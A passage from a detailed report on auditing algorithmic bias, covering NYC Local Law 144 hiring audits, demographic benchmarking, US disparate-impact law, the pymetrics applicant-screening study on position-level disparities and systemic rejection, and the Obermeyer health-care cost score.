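The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer may therefore need an audit for a model that another employer can use without one. In practice, each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

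For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in late 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. But an employer without an audit may still be complying with the law, because it may not use a covered tool, and outsiders can't tell whether it does. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

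Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is only $500 to $1,500 a day, so withholding the audit is a rational choice for a cautious employer.

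Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. (One audit contains many ratios, so this figure is less different from Wright's than it appears.) They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range within which a group's true selection rate must lie:

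lowest possible rate = known selections ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest possible rate = (known selections + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

For example, suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. The true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. If the most selected group's rate is 60%, the auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.83, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.56 or as high as 1.11. In the worst case, which assigns all the unknown applicants to one group at a time, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

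The city has done little to enforce the law. It relies mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know whether a covered tool has scored them, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one. DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

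Enforcement may now become tougher. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, and it has more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Demographic benchmarking

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still cover only people who applied. In *Demographic Benchmarking*, Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025) propose comparing applicants with a reference population. All three work at Eticas, the auditing company behind the three-dataset method. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool that Eticas sells to automate Local Law 144 audits.

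The benchmarking paper uses the same symbols for different things in different formulas, so it is easier to restate the measures. For each group *g*, let *e* be its expected share, taken from the reference population, and *o* its observed share of the applicants. With *n* groups:

total disparity = sum over all groups of |*e* − *o*|

normalised disparity = (1 ÷ *n*) × sum over all groups of (|*e* − *o*| ÷ *e*)

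Total disparity is zero when the applicants match the population and approaches 200 percentage points when almost all applicants come from groups that are nearly absent from the population. Half the total is the share of applicants who would have to belong to a different group for the pool to match the population. Large groups dominate this total. Normalised disparity instead measures each gap relative to the group's expected size, so a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants instead of the expected 1% counts as much as one that makes up 20% instead of 40%.

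To examine outcomes, the auditor replaces *o* with the group's share of the people selected. The paper's normalised version of this calculation appears to divide by that share instead of the expected share, *e*. If so, the auditor would have to divide by zero when a tool selects nobody from a group. Dividing by *e* avoids this.

The method needs no outcome labels and no access to the model, so an outsider can apply it to published audits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues took the applicant counts from three of them. RippleMatch is a recruiting platform for students and recent graduates, ADP is a payroll and personnel company that also supplies hiring software, and Sheppard Mullin is a law firm. These are the largest groups in the first two audits, as percentages:

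| Group | US benchmark | New York benchmark | RippleMatch applicants | RippleMatch selected | ADP applicants | ADP selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.1 | 15.9 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Black | 12.9 | 20.2 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Hispanic | 20.5 | 27.2 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| White | 54.7 | 32.0 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 40.7 | 42.3 |

The Asian share of RippleMatch's pool is more than eight times that of the US benchmark, and the white share is about a quarter of the benchmark's. The Black share of ADP's pool is nearly twice the benchmark's.

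### Why impact ratios miss the gap

The impact ratios can be calculated from the table, because a group's share of the people selected divided by its share of the applicants equals its selection rate divided by the overall selection rate. For Asian applicants at RippleMatch, this figure is 59.5 ÷ 61.0, or 0.98. The highest figure among the sizeable groups is 1.11, for people of two or more races, who make up 7.5% of the applicants and 8.3% of those selected. Dividing each group's figure by 1.11 gives impact ratios of 0.88 for Asian, 0.91 for white, 0.93 for Black and 0.94 for Hispanic applicants. At ADP, where white applicants have the highest selection rate, the ratios are 0.88 for Asian, 0.94 for Black and 0.96 for Hispanic applicants.

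All of these are above 0.8. They would be the same if Asian applicants made up 6% of RippleMatch's pool instead of 61%, as long as each group's selection rate didn't change. The figures for sex don't depend on each group's share of applicants either. Women are 41% of RippleMatch's applicants and 52% of the US benchmark, but the tool selects them slightly more often than men.

The 2% exception makes this worse, because if a barrier keeps enough of a group from applying, the auditor no longer has to report how the tool treats those who do. Hispanic women are 14.5% of the New York benchmark and 10.5% of the US one, but only 1.8% of RippleMatch's applicants, so the auditor may leave out their impact ratio.

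The exception also affects groups that are small everywhere. If an applicant pool matched New York's population exactly, six of the 14 combinations of race and sex in the audit would fall below 2%. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had used the exception to omit 20% of all ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. Native Americans are 0.65% of RippleMatch's applicants and 0.49% of those selected, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.68. That ratio may be based on only a few people, so it isn't good evidence of discrimination, but no other racial group in the RippleMatch figures has a ratio below 0.8.

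### Choosing the reference population

Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe their benchmark as the active workforce, but their filter keeps everyone aged 16 or over. The New York column totals about 7.3 million people in a city of 8.8 million, so it includes pensioners, full-time students and others who aren't looking for work. The non-Hispanic white share in the US column, 54.7%, also looks a few points too low. The 2020 census put that share at 57.8% of all US residents, and it should be higher among people aged 16 or over, because white Americans are older on average.

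Errors of this size don't matter for RippleMatch, where the gaps are enormous, but for the other two pools the choice of benchmark changes the result. Applied to the seven racial groups that the audits cover, the two formulas give:

| Applicant pool | Total disparity, US | Total disparity, New York | Normalised disparity, US | Normalised disparity, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RippleMatch | 115 points | 99 points | 1.6 | 1.4 |
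| ADP | 35 points | 27 points | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sheppard Mullin | 28 points | 56 points | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Sheppard Mullin's applicants match the US benchmark most closely by total disparity, while ADP's match the New York benchmark most closely. The paper uses the US figures because the audits don't report where applicants live, and the law doesn't require all of them to be from New York. ADP's share of Black applicants is 12 percentage points above the US benchmark but less than 5 points above the New York one. If most of ADP's applicants applied for jobs in New York or other cities with large Black populations, location may explain most of the gap with the US benchmark.

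The normalised measure also has a problem, because a very small group can dominate it. When the benchmark changes from the US to New York, ADP's total disparity falls but its normalised disparity more than doubles. Most of the increase comes from Pacific Islanders, who are over-represented, at 0.22% of ADP's applicants compared with 0.04% of New Yorkers. They account for about two-thirds of the normalised score.

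Even a large and reliable gap has several possible explanations. RippleMatch recruits mainly from universities, so its applicants will resemble students in the fields its clients hire from more than they resemble all adults. The applicant pool also depends on which universities it works with, where the jobs are, and whether students hear about the platform from friends. The shares exclude people who decline to state their race, which distorts the comparison if some groups decline more often. An access barrier could also contribute, but the figures don't distinguish it from the other explanations. White people have the largest shortfall in RippleMatch's pool, and few observers would take that alone as proof that the platform excludes them.

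A narrower reference population would remove some of these explanations. For RippleMatch, a sensible choice would be recent graduates with the right degrees who live where the jobs are. But that comparison would hide any effect of unequal schooling on who gets those degrees. Galdon Clavell and colleagues want their benchmark to reflect this sort of structural bias, in which group membership influences what people study and which jobs they enter, so the auditor needs the broad population.

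The auditor can use both and split the gap:

share of applicants ÷ share of population = (share of qualified people ÷ share of population) × (share of applicants ÷ share of qualified people)

Suppose a group is 20% of local adults, 8% of qualified graduates and 6% of applicants. Its share of applicants is 0.3 times its share of adults, which is the product of 0.4 (graduates relative to adults) and 0.75 (applicants relative to graduates). Most of the decline happens before anyone sees the vacancy, so an employer that wants to fix it would have to pay for training or drop a degree requirement. Better advertising might raise the 0.75. Local Law 144 audits don't contain enough detail for this calculation, because they usually pool different jobs, and 62% of those that Gerchick and colleagues examined didn't identify the job.

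### How US courts choose a comparison group

US courts faced the same choice long before hiring software existed. In Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977), the federal government accused a suburban district near St Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Under 2% of its teachers were Black. The trial court compared this with the district's pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and found no discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and said the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant local labour market.

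The parties disagreed about whether that market included the city of St Louis. In St Louis County and the city together, 15.4% of teachers were Black. Without the city, which had been trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black, the figure was 5.7%. Over two years Hazelwood had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black. At 15.4%, the expected number was 62, and the Court noted that the shortfall was more than six standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance. At 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which area to use for the comparison.

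Hazelwood concerned intentional discrimination, but courts use the same kind of comparison in disparate-impact cases, where claimants don't have to prove intent. For RippleMatch, this comparison would require figures for qualified candidates in each job's recruiting area instead of a benchmark of all adults.

In Dothard v. Rawlinson, decided on the same day, the Court gave more weight to people who never applied. Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. National figures showed that the two rules together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men, an impact ratio of roughly 0.6. The state objected that these figures described the general population and not its applicants. The Court replied that the applicants might not reflect the pool of potential applicants, because women who knew they were too short or too light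 might not apply.

In Dothard, the Court was willing to use population data to measure this access barrier, which a selection rate leaves out. But the case was unusually easy because the rule was public, everyone could tell whether they met it, and its effect on women and men was simple to calculate. Someone who claims that an employer's choice of platform keeps Hispanic women away would first have to show that the platform causes the shortfall. The published counts could justify asking the employer for more data, but they wouldn't prove the claim.

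### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

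In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the EEOC's hiring guidelines and argued that the law itself covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office would presume aptitude tests and background checks to be job-related and would require claimants to show that the challenged practice, not an outside factor, caused the disparity. A census comparison would be very weak evidence under that test, since schooling, location and a platform's audience are outside factors.

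The order and the opinion guide federal agencies but don't repeal the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and rejected applicants can still bring their own suits against employers. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the doctrine remains valid and that the Office of Legal Counsel misdescribes how claimants prove a case, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Until the Supreme Court rules on the question, an employer that publishes a low impact ratio faces less risk from the federal government, but private claimants can still use the ratio against it.

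Federal policy is also reducing the data available for comparisons. Since 1966, large companies have reported the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year, broken down by job category. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). These reports cover people who hold each type of job, so for many purposes they provide a better reference population than a count of everyone over 16. The Census Bureau's household surveys also record occupation, but they can't show whom a particular company employs. New York may also need to redraft part of Local Law 144, which defines its racial and sex categories by reference to the federal form used for these reports.

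## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

Most published New York audits merge many jobs into one table, and none track applicants across employers. Bommasani and colleagues were able to examine individual jobs and applicants using records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had revenues above $5 billion a year, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis.

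These operational data link each decision to an applicant and, for about 40% of applicants, to self-reported race. The company provided the data voluntarily. Under its agreement with the researchers, it had 30 days to remove confidential information from a draft but could not veto the findings.

### How pymetrics trained its models

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. A model built for the position scores their play from 0 to 1 and recommends everyone above 0.5. On average, these models recommend 58% of applicants. The employer then decides whom to interview, but a position attracts about 2,400 applications, so staff are unlikely to look at people the model didn't recommend.

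For each client, pymetrics trained the model to tell two sets of players apart. The positive examples were at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the employer, and the negative examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), a New York audit of the same product, the employees were meant to be "top performers".

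The model is therefore trained to identify people who resemble these employees, and no one in the training data is labelled as doing the job badly. It learns whatever traits separate the employees from other players, whether or not they help with the work. If 60% of the employees play cautiously, compared with 30% of the database, the model will favour cautious players even if caution makes no difference to the job and the employer just happened to hire cautious people.

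Past hiring can carry over in the same way. If 4% of the people in a role are Black, a representative sample of 50 would include two Black employees, and the model would mostly learn how the other 48 play. This can do harm only if play varies with race, as Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suspects it does. She told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that behaviour in the games is probably a proxy for race and that the clients' workforces probably weren't very diverse. One game uses balloons to measure risk tolerance, and Bana points out that a person living near the poverty line sees risk differently. The study has no causal evidence for either suspicion, and the researchers couldn't see who the model employees were. An auditor with the training data could count them by race and test whether the gameplay features predict race.

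*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the company's stated procedure of testing each candidate model against the four-fifths rule and retraining it if necessary before deployment. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a 2021 study by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues that pymetrics funded and co-wrote, examined seven models and found that the company had constrained them to meet the rule. But a test before deployment has to use people other than the job's eventual applicants. If the applicants play the assessment games differently from the test group, a model can pass the test and still produce a large disparity in use. This is one plausible explanation for the disparities in the records, though the researchers didn't have the data to confirm it.

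### Impact ratios for each position

Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications and found that the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position.

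They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The test divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error:

z = (rate of group 1 − rate of group 2) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is their combined selection rate. The gap is significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. Suppose a model recommends 12 of 30 Black applicants (40%) and 174 of 300 white applicants (58%). The impact ratio is 0.69, but z is 1.9, so the position doesn't count. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z is 2.7 and the position counts.

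Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms by luck. To limit these, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of tests grows and keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. Before the correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Afterwards there were 82:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to them |
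|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that had enough data to test, not of all 1,746. The 25.9% is a share of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports 25.9% as a share of Black applicants, but the paper reports that share as 30.7%.

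In these positions, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate that was, on average, 29 percentage points lower than the rate for the most selected group. If the rates had been equal, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have gone forward.

The 82 positions each received about 490 applications from Black applicants, roughly three times as many as the other positions tested. This difference may be partly statistical, because some positions with fewer applications may have equally large gaps that the test couldn't confirm.

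Grouping the positions by occupation hides most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, one position in six showed adverse impact on Black applicants, yet the ratio for the whole occupation was 0.81. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and few positions there had enough data to test.

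An audit by sex alone would have found very little, because only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. When the researchers combined sex and race, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. For Black men, the figure was 35%.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI explains the difference between the pooled and separate results with a vendor whose models favour Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

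| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the selection rates are equal when the jobs are pooled. A Black applicant for the finance job doesn't benefit from the warehouse model selecting Black applicants at a higher rate.

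Bana told Smith that this is roughly the pattern in the data. The published counts suggest a less symmetrical pattern, since 82 positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and only four on white applicants. Pooling can also hide a large disparity in one job by averaging it with jobs that have none. Suppose the screening system recommends 35% of Black applicants and 65% of white applicants for one job, and 58% of both groups for each of three other jobs of the same size. The pooled rates are about 52% and 60%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.87, although the ratio in the first job is 0.54.

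Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation either. The shortfall in the 82 positions amounts to about 7.5 recommendations per 100 Black applications, which is more than the entire pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants. Something elsewhere must offset part of it. Black applicants may have had a slight advantage in other positions, or applied more often to jobs where the models recommended most people. (The comparison is rough, because the shortfall is relative to the most selected group in each position, which isn't always white.)

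An employer reading the vendor's published New York audit would have seen pooled impact ratios of 0.915 for Black and 0.917 for Asian applicants. The audit covers applications from 2022 and leaves out 200,486 people whose sex and race were unknown. The auditor, BABL AI, gave the company an overall "PASS", but the company had done the calculations itself, and BABL AI reviewed its documents, samples of its data and its procedures. The report states that it doesn't certify the model as free of bias.

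It also contains an error that anyone could have found by adding up the published columns. One table lists 197,821 men, while another, which divides men by race, adds up to 237,416. Swapping the labels for men and women in the first table would resolve the conflict, and would mean that the models recommended women slightly more often than men. The mistake doesn't affect the verdict.

### Rejection by every employer

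Even position-level impact ratios treat each employer separately. Suppose 100 people apply to the same two employers and each employer recommends 50 of them. If the decisions are independent, about 25 people will be rejected by both employers, but if both use the same model, that number rises to 50. The selection rates are the same in both cases, so an audit of either employer alone would not reveal the difference.

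An applicant is systemically rejected if every position they apply to turns them down. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that shared algorithms would make this more common. No single employer creates or can observe this barrier to employment. A person can apply to several companies without any recruiter reading their applications.

This could happen at pymetrics in two ways. The company used 42 of its models at more than one employer, so a person who applied to two of these employers could get the same score twice, but this was rare. More often, different models scored an applicant on the same games. Twelve of the games are common to all positions, and pymetrics reuses the results for up to 330 days. Someone who plays badly once can have that result count in every pymetrics application for the next 11 months, and models that weigh the games in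 similar ways will tend to give that person similar scores.

To measure the effect, Bommasani and colleagues compared the observed rate of systemic rejection with the rate they would expect if the positions decided independently. For people who applied to *k* positions:

observed rate = applicants with no recommendation ÷ all applicants to *k* positions

baseline for one applicant = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *sₖ*)

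Each *s* is the selection rate of one position, meaning the share of its applicants who are recommended, and the overall baseline is the average across applicants. If someone applies to three positions with selection rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, their baseline is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. This is how often all three applicants would be rejected if a different random applicant were sent to each position.

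Among people who applied to four positions, 10% (about 3,600 people) were rejected by all of them. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the overall average, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. The researchers calculated their own baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or only about 21 people, were rejected by all ten.

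Applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs, so exceeding the baseline doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the rejections. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of a recommendation at any position and the other half have a 36% chance. The average is 58%, as at pymetrics. Even if every decision is independent once the applicant's type is known, 8.5% of people who apply to four positions will be rejected by all four. Employers who screened by hand could produce the same result by agreeing about who was a strong candidate.

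### Kline's test applications and a simulation

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systemic rejection also exceeds the baseline when companies don't share a vendor. They reanalysed a correspondence study, in which researchers vary details such as the applicant's name while keeping the applications equally attractive. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which applications led to a callback.

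The experimenters generally didn't send the same application to several positions, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name, age group, education and several other details as coming from one person. By this definition, 28.9% of people who applied to four positions heard from none of them, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. With ten applications, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the results were statistically consistent with independent decisions.

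Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may come from having one vendor assess everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to reject the same real applicant. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs, and some of the companies may have used their own screening software. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that use different vendors.

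Correspondence studies are better at isolating discrimination at a single employer. Kline and colleagues found that 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. The 7% isn't comparable with the 10.6% at pymetrics, because Black and white applicants there may differ in more than race.

The researchers also asked whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. They sampled 1,000 people at random, and pymetrics ran its models on their stored gameplay, getting results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone got recommendations from at least 52 models, but some of the models were for jobs in distant places or unrelated fields, where few of these people would apply.

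For a more realistic test, the researchers gave each person a set of plausible positions. If someone applied through model A, and any other applicant in the full records had used both A and B, then B joined that person's set. The average set grew from 1.2 models to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each set and counted how often all of them rejected the person. The rate fell below 0.1% after 25 models, compared with 10 under independence. (A fair coin lands tails ten times in a row with a probability of about 0.1%.)

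Very few people apply that widely to one vendor's clients. In four years, 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, and just 19 people applied to 20 or more. After a recommendation, the employer also still has to choose whom to interview. The simulation is strong evidence that these models' decisions overlap, but because it uses real people's gameplay, it can't show how much of the overlap reflects their suitability for the work.

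### What the records leave out

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. More than half of all positions had too few Black applicants with a recorded race to enter the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the people and positions affected. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who disclose their race perform differently from those who don't.

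Many of the jobs may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, 54% listed none, and the most common city was London. Bana criticised earlier research for including overseas positions, and this study has the same problem. The position-level disparities are real either way, but the four-fifths rule may have no legal force for some of them.

The records contain no measure of how well people did the job, so the researchers can't tell whether the models selected good workers or whether another model would have selected equally good ones with a smaller disparity. Both questions matter under US law if an applicant sues over the disparity. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants past the screening stage to see how they fare, which would help fill this gap.

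The study also covers only the recommendations, not whom the employers interviewed or hired, and some clients divided the scores into three or five bands instead of using a yes or no. It doesn't show how the same applicants would have fared without pymetrics. Human recruiters reading CVs might have produced smaller or larger gaps, so Stanford HAI goes beyond the evidence when it says that the tools "increase racial bias".

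The data also don't cover access barriers before the game stage. The researchers didn't compare the applicants with the wider workforce, and they removed unscored applications, so people who gave up before finishing the games may be missing. All the models come from one vendor and date from 2022 or earlier. Tools that read CVs, including newer ones built on language models, may behave differently. Independent researchers can't easily recheck the results because the team agreed not to share the data and to delete them when its access ended in December 2025.

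### The vendor's response and the Workday case

The agreement allowed pymetrics to begin fixing any problems before publication and to have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes none. Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). The closest thing to a reply is an earlier white paper, in which pymetrics (2023) said that it proactively debiases each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. A company can sincerely debias every model and still miss disparities that appear only among real applicants.

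US courts have not yet settled how far a vendor is liable for such disparities. In Mobley v. Workday, applicants accuse the software company Workday of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. A federal judge refused in June to dismiss the claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November Workday opposed the applicants' request to sue as a class and asked the court to break up an age-discrimination group of more than 15,000 people. Workday argued that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer configures the tools differently. The class-action hearing is due in March 2027 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

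## A US health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

Hospitals know much more than pymetrics did about the people a model does not select. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used hospital records to examine a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They had the score's inputs, its outputs, the target it predicts and the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all four.

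### How the score chose patients

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, more primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

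Ideally, the software would estimate how much each patient would benefit from the programme. This is hard because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. Health systems therefore assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build models to predict need.

The score uses one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

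Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the results. To measure health, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions and checked laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood sugar and blood pressure.

### What a conventional audit would have found

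Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. About 3% of records were above that line, so the selection rates were roughly 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was 0.63, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have reported a disparity against white patients.

The score also passed a calibration test on its own target. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, but they weren't equally ill:

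| Patients compared | Outcome in the following year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median score | Average cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| In the top 5% of scores | Average cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Their blood pressure and diabetes were also worse at any given score. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the gap in blood pressure implies a 7.6% higher death rate and the gap in diabetes implies a 30% higher death rate.

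The disparity appears only when the auditor compares the health of people with the same score. An auditor who compared Black patients' share of the automatic places with their share of total illness could still have missed it, because the two shares were almost the same. Black patients averaged 1.9 active conditions and white patients 1.2, so Black patients had about 18% of all the chronic illness in the records. But the places are for the sickest few, and Black patients make up a larger share of that group than of all illness.

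### From unequal access to a lower score

The two calibration results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $4,000 on Black patients. A prediction of $20,000 is then correct for a white patient with four conditions and for a Black patient with five. In this example, the score is perfectly calibrated for cost, but Black patients have 25% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

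In the real data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had less surgery in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The model could reproduce this gap without data on patients' race. If a patient misses specialist appointments because the clinic is far away, their claims for that year are low. Low claims in one year are a good predictor of low claims in the next, so the model gives the patient a lower score. The patient is then less likely to get a nurse who could have helped them attend their appointments.

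Obermeyer and colleagues couldn't determine how much each possible cause contributed to the lower spending. Poorer patients can have trouble getting transport, time off work or child care even when insured. Race can also affect care directly. In a trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The paper also cites research on Black patients' lower trust in the health system and on doctors who misjudge their pain.

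This is a case of structural discrimination. It also involves an access barrier that a census comparison wouldn't detect, because Black patients were in the claims files but had too little treatment recorded.

Most of the audit methods in the previous sections would have missed the problem for a related reason. An auditor would have measured error rates and calibration against cost, and a more accurate model would have reproduced the spending gap more closely. A check for disparities in the label would have found higher average costs for Black patients than for White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because the Black patients were much sicker. None of the ten signals in the three-dataset method compares the target with a better measure of what it stands for.

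The auditor needs a measure of health that doesn't depend on spending. A count of diagnosed conditions still partly depends on it, because a doctor has to see patients to diagnose them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the ways that poor care distorts medical data. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger than 26.3%. Laboratory results help to check this, but only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

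The same problem can arise whenever a developer uses something measurable to represent a vaguer goal. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better. A model could predict lateness perfectly for every group and still rank the best workers too low.

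Cost can be a reasonable target because it is easy to obtain from claims and these programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by cost when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that spending forecasts can properly inform insurance prices and reserves, but that predicted spending alone may be the wrong way to find people who would benefit from more care.

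### Where the 46.5% comes from

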